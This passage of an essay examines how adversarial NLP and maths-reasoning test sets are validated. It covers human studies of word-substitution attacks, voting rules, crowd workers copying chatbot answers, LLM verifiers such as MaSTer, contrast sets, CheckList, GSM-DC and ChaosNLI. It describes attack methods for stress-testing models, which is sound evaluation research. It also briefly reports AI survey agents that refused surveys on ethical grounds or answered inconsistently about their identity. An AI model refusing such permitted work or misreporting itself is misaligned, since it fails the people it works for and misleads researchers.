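| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
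| All attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

On the label question, the first five attacks did significantly worse than the unaltered reviews, but the other four did not. The paper's introduction reports that participants put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original, but also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews.

Reversing a review's sentiment lowers accuracy by about 78 points, because readers who were right 88.78% of the time are now right 11.22% of the time. Making a review so unclear that readers guess lowers accuracy by about 39 points. The remaining 17-point gap is therefore equally consistent with attacks that reversed 22% of the reviews and attacks that made 44% of them unreadable. The difference matters to a test maker, who would need to relabel reversed reviews but remove unreadable ones.

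Suspicion is a poor guide to validity. Across the nine attacks, the share of texts that readers suspected correlates at only about 0.1 with the share they labelled correctly, while the rating for preserved meaning correlates at about 0.87. Nine attacks make a small sample, but the difference between the two correlations is large. BAE and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit the surrounding text, but a word can fit and still reverse the meaning, as when "dull" replaces "delightful". A filter that rejected suspicious texts would favour BAE over Kuleshov, although readers gave the official label to only 55.4% of BAE's texts, compared with 86.8% of Kuleshov's.

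The number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether readers chose the official label, though readers were more suspicious of texts with more altered words. This is evidence against using a cap on altered words instead of asking people. The readers' command of English also made no difference to the labels they chose.

People noticed many of the changes, but less reliably than the suspicion figures suggest. Participants read at the start of the questionnaire that a program had replaced words in some texts, so they were looking for tampering, and they also suspected a fifth of the unaltered reviews. In the altered texts they suspected, they picked out 45.28% of the changed words. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told them how many words had changed, they found 52.38%.

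The paper's finding about grammar probably comes from reading the answers backwards. It reports that readers saw grammar errors more often in texts they took to be human than in texts they took to be altered. It also ranks CLARE as having the most errors when readers saw only the altered text but the fewest new errors when they saw the original beside it, with BERT-ATTACK the other way round. But the question was whether the text "respects" the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant the grammar was correct. If the analysis counted "yes" answers as reports of errors, that mistake would explain both results. Readers would then have suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical of being altered, and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, as one would expect. The mistake would not affect the figures for labels, suspicion or meaning.

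### What a vote can correct

Makers usually ask several people and set a rule for how many must agree. Suppose each of $n$ judges independently gives the official answer with probability $p$, and the item needs at least $m$ such votes. The chance that it passes is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{j=m}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

With five judges and two possible labels, the usual rules give these results:

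| Kind of item | Chance that one judge gives the official answer | Passes with three of five votes | Passes with four of five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and clear, judges right 80% of the time | 80% | 94.2% | 73.7% |
| Sound but difficult, judges right 60% of the time | 60% | 68.3% | 33.7% |
| Wrong official answer, judges right 80% of the time | 20% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 items, 800 are sound and clear, 100 are sound but difficult, and 100 have a wrong official answer. Requiring three votes out of five keeps about 754 clear items, 68 difficult ones and 6 with wrong answers. Requiring four, as Adversarial GLUE does, keeps about 590, 34 and 1. The stricter rule removes five more items with wrong answers, but also about 200 more sound ones. Difficult items fall from 10% of the pool to 8% of the set under the three-vote rule and 5% under the four-vote rule.

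A difficult but valid item and an ambiguous one may both get 60% of their votes for the official answer, so benchmark makers who raise the agreement threshold to remove ambiguous items also remove some of the difficult items they wanted.

All these figures assume that the judges make mistakes independently. If instead a fifth of the wrong official answers look right to everybody, and nobody misses the others, each judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers, as in the table. But the same 20% now pass under every voting rule, even a unanimous vote of a hundred people. If half of that error rate comes from items that mislead everybody and the rest from independent mistakes, 11% of the wrong items pass with three of five votes and 10% with four of five. Requiring more votes then removes almost no additional wrong items but discards more sound ones.

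A judge can be consistent and still be inaccurate. The volunteer who labelled images for Guo saw some of them twice, and gave the same answer on all 12 repeats that they could decide both times. But on control images with known labels, the same volunteer accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones.

High agreement between judges can be misleading when faults are rare. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 146 test questions written by language models for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of the questions, but they would have agreed on 100% if neither had flagged anything. The reported figures imply that both raters flagged one question and only one rater flagged each of four others. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. On a five-point scale for ambiguity, alpha was −0.88, meaning that the raters disagreed more than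 chance would predict. These ratings therefore give little information about how many questions were ambiguous.

### When workers ask a chatbot

Workers who paste an item into the same chatbot share its errors, which voting cannot remove. If two of five workers do this, the panel effectively has four judges, and the chatbot's answer counts twice.

When crowd workers copy their votes from a chatbot, the damage to an adversarial set depends on how its items were chosen or written. If the makers kept an item because a chatbot's answer differed from the official one, a vote copied from that chatbot will usually go against the official answer whether or not it is right, and the panel will reject valid items along with bad ones. If a language model wrote both the item and its official answer, a copied vote will tend to repeat any mistake in that answer, and the bad item will pass.

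Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first measurement of how often crowd workers use language models. They paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts from summaries people had written for an earlier study, then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It attributed 21 (46%) to a language model at a 50% probability threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. They also recorded keystrokes as a check. The classifier labeled all five summaries typed without any pasting as human, which is reassuring, though five is a very small sample.

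They had chosen the task because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the 33–46% is weak evidence about workers who only have to click "positive" or "negative". *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated the share at around 30% on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. The paper also found that the assisted answers were good but similar to one another, which is a more serious problem when workers are voting than when they are writing summaries.

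The newest evidence suggests a much lower rate across ordinary online studies. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, rather than inferring ChatGPT use from the text. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68% of them had used it on a study at least once, they used it in only 1.0% of submissions, with no detectable rise over the period.

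The difference between the two rates strongly affects majority votes. Assuming that assisted votes are spread at random across panels, if a third of all votes came from one chatbot, its votes would make up the majority on about 20% of five-person panels. If 1% did, they would make up the majority on about 1 panel in 100,000.

The assisted submissions were concentrated among a few workers, however. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of them, so a validation job that relies on a few very active workers could have a share of assisted submissions far above or below the average. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, so the figures may miss some AI use. They may also overstate it, because weekly ChatGPT users probably use it more on studies than other workers do. The figures come only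 from Prolific, and nobody has made the same measurement on Mechanical Turk, where crowd workers checked most of the older sets.

Benchmark makers should not rely on Prolific to catch AI-assisted submissions. Its detector screens only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats that a validity check uses. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

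Programs that complete whole studies without a person seem to be rare so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Çelebi and colleagues found in March 2026 that 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested agents built on Gemini, Claude and Perplexity in February 2026. Some refused to fill in surveys on ethical grounds. The agents answered inconsistently when asked which language model they used, but the paper found that simply asking worked surprisingly well. Agents have improved quickly since then, so checks that worked in early 2026 need regular retesting.

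### Language models as checkers

If some workers consult a model anyway, makers can consult one directly and know which model it was. Cost is a strong reason to do so. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid Prolific participants £3 for a questionnaire covering 14 texts, and at that rate five readings of 1,000 items would cost about £1,100. A model can check the same items in minutes, and check them all again if the makers reword the instruction. It also applies the same wording to every item, and fatigue doesn't affect its later judgments.

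A judge's knowledge may matter more than its cost. Most crowd workers can tell whether a review is positive, but not whether a reworded competition problem still has the same solution. For items like that, the realistic alternatives to a model are an expensive specialist or no check.

Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, built an attack around such a checker. In their system, MaSTer, a language model rewrites a maths problem and the model under test answers it. A verifier then receives the original problem, its correct answer, the rewritten problem and the new answer, and judges whether the core meaning is preserved and whether the new answer is wrong. If both are true, the attack has succeeded. If not, the rewriter gets the verdict as feedback and tries again. MaSTer runs five of these series in parallel, each with up to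 three attempts.

In one successful case, a customer buys 16 glasses, and every second glass costs 60% of the usual price. The rewritten problem adds a $10 vase, with an instruction to ignore it. The answer is still $64, but an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 included the vase's price and answered $74.

Qwen2.5-32B did both the rewriting and the verifying in most of the experiments. Hou and colleagues had three graduate-level annotators examine 150 of the successes it had approved. The annotators judged 98% valid by majority vote, compared with 90.67% when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. They also accepted 117 of the 120 in a further sample.

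These are impressive figures for precision, the share of approved items that deserve approval. Hou and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of valid failures that the verifier approves. They argue that missed failures would only mean the models are less robust than reported. That is true of the overall score, but a verifier that regularly rejects one kind of valid rewording also removes that kind of failure from the test, much as a fluency rule removes word salad.

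Precision is also likely to fall as the tested model improves, because true failures become rarer while invalid problems still get approved. For the same reason, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of a better model's apparent failures. If 4 of 200 approved problems are invalid, precision is 98%, but with 4 invalid problems and only 10 true failures, it is 71%. The number of invalid problems may even rise, because the loop stops at its first success and needs more attempts against a strong model, which gives invalid problems more chances to be approved. For problems from AIME 2025, Hou and colleagues used GPT-5 as both rewriter and verifier, but the human checks they report cover only two easier datasets.

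A valid item that a model fails once may not mark a stable weakness. Hou and colleagues ran their main tests with the models' randomness switched off. When they switched it on and gave two models five attempts at each rewritten problem the models had failed, the models answered between 41% and 54% correctly. The verifier had worked as intended, but many of the failures did not recur consistently.

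Zheng and colleagues used models to filter questions that other models had written. Automatic checks removed badly formatted questions. A language model then checked the remaining questions for ambiguity and wrong answer keys, using the question, the official answer and a sample of other models' answers. Together, the filters reduced the set from 16,669 questions to 14,893.

The model checkers removed far more of the difficult questions, cutting 20% of those in the hardest category and 4% in the easiest. They also removed 19% of the questions written to be adversarial and 8% of the ordinary ones. Hard questions may well be wrong more often, but a checker may also flag a valid question because it cannot solve it and other models disagree with the key. The human audit was too small to show which explanation accounts for more of the removals. Across the six models that wrote questions, the correlation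 between the flaws people found and the share of questions removed was 0.46, with an interval from −0.57 to 1.

### Two judges on four kinds of image

Guo's test is more informative because it measured recall as well as precision. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether images matched their labels, and a label counted as rejected only if both models rejected it. Precision is the share of rejected labels that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that were rejected. The human reference was ReImageNet for the first two rows and the volunteer for the other two.

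| Images | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet images selected by failure screens | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, sources other than ImageNet | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

On the screened images, which were enriched for wrong labels, the pair of judges compares well with people. ReaL, the older human relabelling, scored 0.68 for precision and 0.81 for recall on the same images. The judges missed more of the wrong labels than ReaL did, but flagged fewer correct labels as wrong.

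On ImageNet-A, the judges caught 1 of the 14 labels that the volunteer had marked wrong. With so few cases, their true recall could be as high as 34%, and some of the 14 may be the volunteer's mistakes. Even 34% would be half their recall on the screened images. Guo had first tested the judges on ImageNet, where they met the required minimum scores. Correcting their ImageNet-A verdicts with the error rates from those tests gave an estimate that 0–3% of the labels were wrong, while the volunteer found 10%. Someone who relied on the judges would have concluded that ImageNet-A was almost free of errors, even after testing them carefully on similar images.

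Adding a second judge helps less when both judges miss the same wrong labels. On images that eight classifiers had all got wrong, one judge caught 73% of the wrong labels and the other caught 75%. If their misses were independent, about 7% of the wrong labels would get past both. But both caught 66%, so about 18% must have got past both. This may be because some images are difficult for any judge, but the effect is the same as when people share an error.

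### When the judge and the tested model share a blind spot

Using a language model as the judge becomes circular when it makes the same mistakes as the model being tested. If the official answer is wrong and both models accept it, the judge approves the item and the tested model gets credit for a wrong answer. If the official answer is right but both models get the item wrong, the judge may reject the correct answer, and the benchmark loses an item that would have shown the tested model's failure.

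A language model judge can change a ranking by rejecting valid items that a related model gets wrong. Suppose two models each score 90% on 1,000 valid items, and their mistakes are unrelated. A judge closely related to the first model makes the same mistake on 60 of that model's 100 failures, and removes those 60 items. The first model now has 900 right out of 940, or 95.7%. Only about 6 of the removed items were ones the second model got wrong, so it still scores about 90%. The first model now leads by almost six points, and a human audit of the items that passed would not reveal the problem, because all of them are valid.

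MaSTer came close to this arrangement in one experiment, where Qwen2.5-32B was the rewriter, the verifier and the model under test. It failed on 22.0% of the problems, compared with 25.3% for Gemma3-27B and 27.3% for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, Qwen2.5-32B's failure rate rose to 29.3%, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B's 29.0%. With 300 problems per model, the original gaps could be due to chance, and GPT-4o may be a better attacker. But a shared blind spot would produce gaps in the same direction. The only accuracy figure that Hou and colleagues give for the verifier is its precision among approved items, which could not reveal such a blind spot. Checking for one would require reading the rewritten problems that the verifier rejected.

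## How can an adversarial test set be built so that its score can be interpreted?

Even a judge who makes no mistakes on individual items could approve a set that tests the wrong things. Whether the approved items fairly measure an ability depends on how the makers chose them, and researchers disagree about whether it helps to choose items that models fail. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this practice obscures the abilities a benchmark should measure, while Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench on the view that it helps.

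### Coverage or difficulty?

Bowman and Dahl hold that a benchmark must cover the full range of skills its task requires. A failure screen deletes every item the adversary model answers correctly, so the test can lose skills the adversary has mastered, and a later model that lacks one of them loses no points. They also object to the incentive this creates, because a new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the adversary's without making fewer.

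Testing only on items that an adversary model fails can reverse the ranking of other models. Suppose the adversary fails 100 items in a pool of 1,000, and those 100 become the test. A new model that fails 200 other items is 80% accurate on the pool but scores 100% on the test. A second model that fails only 50 items, all among the adversary's 100, is 95% accurate on the pool but scores 50% on the test. Reversals are milder in practice because real models share many of their errors, but Phang and colleagues did find that models related to the adversary fell in the rankings. Coverage can also shrink. In AdversarialQA, comparison questions were far rarer when people wrote against BERT than against BiDAF.

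The case for dynamic collection also begins with a premise that both sides accept, that static test sets saturate. Once models reach the top of the scale, the test can no longer measure improvement. Kiela and colleagues note that models saturated GLUE within a year. Bowman and Dahl add that the makers of its successor, SuperGLUE, had to reject most of the submitted tasks because BERT already matched a majority vote of crowd workers on them.

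Bowman and Dahl would use harder or much larger static test sets. Telling apart two models at 80% and 81% takes a few thousand items. They estimate that telling apart 98% and 98.1% would take a hundred times as many, which looks too high. If the models' errors are independent, the number of items needed grows with $p(1-p)/d^2$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $d$ the gap. The smaller gap multiplies that number by 100, but scores near 98% vary less by chance, so the total increase is about twelvefold. They estimate that half a million items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Dynamic collection is also expensive, at about $1 per item for Adversarial NLI compared with $0.50 for SNLI.

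Kiela and colleagues also argue that high scores hide failures, and that for critical systems the worst case matters more than the average. The evidence for hidden failures is strong, but researchers can find them without a failure screen, as the next two designs show. How much the worst case matters depends on the test's purpose, as it did with AddAny's word strings. A worst-case search helps someone decide whether to expose a system to hostile users, but the resulting percentage can't replace a score on a representative set.

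The two sides disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Bowman and Dahl would welcome occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid items that each system gets wrong. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every earlier round and on good static test sets, and using several different models as adversaries. They concede that nobody can guarantee that today's adversaries represent future models.

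### Contrast sets: experts change the answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the people who built a dataset should edit its test items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. For a pair of photographs, "the left image contains twice the number of dogs as the right image" might become "three times the number". People make the edits without using a model, so the edits don't follow one model's quirks. The team did this for ten datasets, most of which took one to three minutes per item.

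An item is valid here because an expert wrote it with a particular answer in mind. Gardner and colleagues advise against using crowd workers, who would have to learn which skills the dataset is meant to test. To check the edited items, they answered samples from four datasets themselves, and nobody answered their own edits. They scored 0.4 to 3 points lower on the edited items than on the originals for three datasets, and 6.8 points lower for Quoref, which tests what words refer to. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15.1 points, a little over twice as much. The human drop on Quoref could be chance, since the sample was perhaps a hundred items, but the result is still weak evidence that the edited items are no harder.

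The main score is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edit right. It is always lower than ordinary accuracy. If each original has one edit and the model's errors on the two versions are unrelated, its expected consistency is its accuracy on the originals multiplied by its accuracy on the edits.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Both right, if errors are unrelated | Both right, measured |
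|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| ROPES (applying a stated cause to a new case) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 29.8% | 17.3% |

Consistency adds little to the two accuracies for the first three results, but it is informative for the sentence-structure result. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A parser that always picks the same word gets one sentence in each pair right but never both. The measured consistency of 17.3% is well below 29.8%, which fits Gardner and colleagues' explanation that the parser mostly did not use the words after "with".

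Edits that change the answer can expose overstability but not oversensitivity. They also miss whatever the experts didn't think of. Bowman and Dahl make this objection to expert-written examples in general, since researchers tend to test the phenomena they already study. Gardner and colleagues accept that a contrast set can show a model lacks a skill but can't confirm that it has one.

### CheckList: one decision covers hundreds of items

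Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, moved the human judgement earlier. Their method, CheckList, is a grid with abilities such as negation or word order as rows and three types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another. A directional test makes a change whose effect is known; for example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

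Templates supply many of the items. A tester writes "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and lists words for each slot, and a program produces every combination. If the template and the lists are sound, each sentence is too, so nobody has to approve the sentences one at a time. A mistake in a template spoils every item made from it, but a reviewer can find the mistake by reading one line.

BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the ordinary test sentences that contained negation. On template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Three commercial systems failed at least 90% of them. These systems date from 2019 and 2020, but the results show that a model can have a high average score and still fail on most sentences of one kind, and that such a failure can be found without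 an adversary.

A valid item can still give a misleading result. BERT failed 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the model's confidence was low, and confidence can be high for reasons that have little to do with how well the model reads the sentence. Invariance tests can instead overstate a model's ability, because a model that labels everything positive passes all of them.

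CheckList finds only failures that somebody thinks to test. Its list of abilities and its templates help people think of more. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who had both found an average of 6.2 notable bugs, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the method doesn't address worst-case security. A failure rate on a template also doesn't measure how often users write such sentences.

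### GSM-DC: adding the distractor after the solution

When a test adds distractors to a problem, the program that builds the problem can ensure that the answer stays correct. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark of school maths problems built this way. Each problem begins as a graph in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it, without forming loops. The program picks out the path of steps that leads to the answer, then adds distractors. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never back, so no distractor can affect the answer. The last step turns the graph into sentences.

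In the published example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. Other sentences give the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and define the number of Seafood Supermarkets in terms of the number of Meat Markets. Both quantities are irrelevant because the question asks for the number of Meat Markets.

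Most readers would answer 16, but the official answer is 1 because GSM-DC counts modulo 5, starting again from 0 after 4, to keep the arithmetic small. The graph guarantees that the distractors don't change the correct answer, but readers may not know this convention, so the item is valid only with instructions that explain it.

Yang and colleagues score each solution on whether every step is correct, whether it uses the right quantities, and whether the final answer is right. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1 got every step right in 26% of cases with one distractor and 2% with fifteen. Grok-3-Beta's rate fell from 43% to 19%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, partly because the arithmetic is modulo 5, so a guess among the five possible answers is right a fifth of the time. The score for using the right quantities may be too strict, because it allows no extraneous ones. A solver who calculates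 an irrelevant quantity and then ignores it could lose the point.

GSM-DC can vary the number of distractors precisely, which no crowd-checked set can do. But it can expose only the failures that its stock sentences provoke. It could not include the old sale price that made a shop problem ambiguous in the GSM-Symbolic rebuild, or expose a failure that depends on natural phrasing.

### When the votes are the answer

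These designs all assume that each item has one right answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) tested that assumption by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 existing items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes about 1,500 items each from SNLI and MNLI on which the original five workers had split three to two.

Some of those splits arose only because the sample was small. One item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the first five workers said yes, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose "neutral". The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Other splits reflected real disagreement. For an item describing a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, 50 workers said it followed that the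 person "is falling to safety with the parachute" and 50 chose "neutral".

Accuracy treats the parachute item as a coin toss. Nie and colleagues instead compare the model's probabilities $q$ with the human shares $p$, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/m_i)$ measures how far $p$ is from $m$. It is 0 when the model's probabilities match the human shares. On the parachute item, a model that gives each of the two labels 50% scores 0, and a model that is certain of one label gets the same penalty whichever label it picks.

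A second group of 100 people came within 0.07 of the first group on the MNLI items, so the disagreement is stable across groups of readers. On the same measure, where lower is better, models from 2020 scored between 0.31 and 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.30 from giving all three labels equal probability. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, so many of their apparent errors were on items without a clear answer.

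In newer reasoning models, predicting the majority label and predicting annotator disagreement still depend on different factors. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven open models one another's written reasoning. On the MNLI items, the source of the reasoning explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how closely a model's probabilities matched the share of humans choosing each label. Most of the variation in that match depended on which model was answering. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) also concludes that the two tasks need separate evaluation.

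Scoring against the full spread of votes is better than discarding disputed items when the task is to model how people understand language and the disagreement comes from different reasonable readings, because discarding those items would leave only the ones people easily agree on. It would be a mistake to keep disputed items in a maths test, where a popular wrong answer is still wrong, or when an attack has garbled the text and the votes are guesses. For multiple-choice tests, Bowman and Dahl suggest a compromise in which each question has one debatable option and all the others are clearly wrong.

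Five votes are too few for this kind of scoring. If readers are evenly split between two labels, the measured share for either label has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100. Nie and colleagues paid up to five cents per label, or about $5 for 100 labels on an item. Because they wanted to measure disagreement, they couldn't use it to identify careless workers. Instead, they mixed in items on which more than 95% of earlier workers had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of those right.

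### What benchmark papers report

Few benchmark makers give readers enough information to judge such choices. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmark papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 39% chose at least some of their items because they were easy to obtain. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so these percentages are approximate.

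The review ends with a checklist for benchmark makers. Several entries are relevant to human filtering: verifying the quality and relevance of every item, describing the raters, using scores that reflect variation in subjective labels, and analysing whether failures come from something other than the intended ability. Another entry is sampling items that represent the whole task. But the checklist doesn't include reporting how many candidates the makers rejected, why they rejected them, or which model's failures they used to choose items. Readers therefore might not be able to tell how filtering changed a benchmark, even if it satisfied every entry.

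### Separating hard items from ill-posed ones

Zheng and colleagues do publish the composition of their benchmark before and after filtering, which is how readers can tell that the filters removed adversarial questions more often than ordinary ones. They also look for bad questions in a second way, by examining how a panel of models answers those that passed the filters. For each one that a program can mark, they calculate difficulty, the share of the panel that answers correctly, and discrimination:

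$$r_i=\mathrm{corr}_a\big(c_{a,i},\,T_a^{(-i)}\big)$$

Here $c_{a,i}$ is 1 if model $a$ answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and $T_a^{(-i)}$ is the model's score on the other questions. If only the three best of ten models solve a question, $r_i$ is high and the question is probably just hard. If only the three worst solve it, $r_i$ is negative, which suggests a wrong answer key, as in AdvScore.

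With ten models, a single question's discrimination value is very noisy. When the true correlation is zero, chance alone typically moves the value by about 0.3 in either direction, which is as large as the average discrimination of the best question writer in the study. The method also fails on the questions where an adversarial test needs it most, those that all ten models miss. These questions have no variation to correlate, so someone who can work out the answer has to read each one to tell whether it is extremely hard or has a wrong answer key.

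Zheng and colleagues report that models whose questions failed the filters more often also wrote less discriminating questions, with a correlation of −0.62. They suggest that many apparently hard sets are hard because they are flawed. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on six models, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5-mini, which did best on both measures.

### A worked validation report

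In this invented example, a team has 1,000 reading questions that attack programs have altered, 400 with typos, 400 with synonym swaps and 200 with added sentences. Five workers answer each altered question without seeing the official answer, and an expert reads the questions on which fewer than four of them agree. Each worker's batch mixes the attack types. Wang and colleagues gave workers ten items from the same attack at a time, which may have let the workers get used to that attack.

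| Stage | Typos | Synonyms | Added sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Removed by a program (duplicates, broken text) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Removed because workers agreed on another answer | 5 | 70 | 15 | 90 |
| Removed by the expert after workers split | 15 | 70 | 15 | 100 |
| Accepted | 370 | 240 | 160 | 770 |

The rows separate kinds of loss that a single filter rate would combine. Only the 90 questions in the third row give strong evidence that an attack changed the answer. Calling all 230 rejections "invalid attacks" would more than double the apparent number of attacks that changed the answer.

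The columns illustrate a shift in mix like the one in Adversarial GLUE. Typos rise from 40% of the candidates to 48% of the test, and synonyms fall from 40% to 31%. If model A scores 90% on typos, 60% on synonyms and 70% on added sentences, its overall score is 76.5%. Weighting the three scores by the original mix gives 74%, so the filter made the test slightly easier for model A. A reader can apply other weights if typos are rare in the intended use.

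**Votes.** The team releases all five votes for every question.

| Votes for the official answer | Questions | Model A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 560 | 82% |
| Four | 160 | 66% |
| Three or fewer, restored by the expert | 50 | 50% |

Readers can drop the last row if they distrust the expert, or use only the first if they want undisputed questions. That choice changes model A's score from 76.5% to 82%, so a rival's two-point lead under a different voting rule would not show that the rival is better. The questions in the lower rows may be harder, lower in quality, or both.

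The team also publishes the 230 rejected questions with the reasons, since an audit of only the accepted questions can't show how many sound ones were rejected. Suppose an outside linguist reads the 70 synonym questions that the expert rejected and finds that 21 were sound. If all 240 accepted synonym questions are sound too, the process kept 240 of at least 261 sound synonym questions, or at most 92%.

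After the human check, the team runs three adversary models from different developers on the questions. It marks the questions each model fails and keeps the rest in the test set.

| Model | All 770 questions | The 181 that A failed | The 185 that B failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.5% | 0% | 57% |
| B | 76.0% | 56% | 0% |
| C | 80.5% | 67% | 66% |

Models A and B are about equally good, but whichever one supplied the failures would look far worse. Model C leads both on the full set, and its score hardly depends on the choice of adversary. Readers should therefore treat the first column as the main result and use the others to study particular weaknesses.

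All three models fail 45 questions. Selecting questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, so two specialists answer these 45 from scratch, along with 100 chosen at random from the other 725. They find nine wrong keys among the 45 and two among the 100. That suggests about 24 wrong keys in the whole test, or 3%, although the random sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Differences between models that score above 95% would then be hard to interpret.

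To set a human baseline, people who took no part in the voting answer a random sample of the accepted questions. Others answer the same questions in their original form, so nobody sees both versions. People score 94% on the originals and 91% on the altered versions, while model A falls from 93% to 76.5%. The alterations therefore lower people's scores by 3 points and the model's by 16.5, which is good evidence that the model has a weakness most readers don't share.

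The new people also answer the 100 questions that the expert rejected after a split vote. They score 58% on these, and model A scores 50%. Adding the questions back would lower the human score to about 87% and the model's to about 73%. The human lead would shrink only from 14.5 points to about 14, so rejecting them hardly affects the comparison. A much larger change would have meant that the filter created most of the lead.
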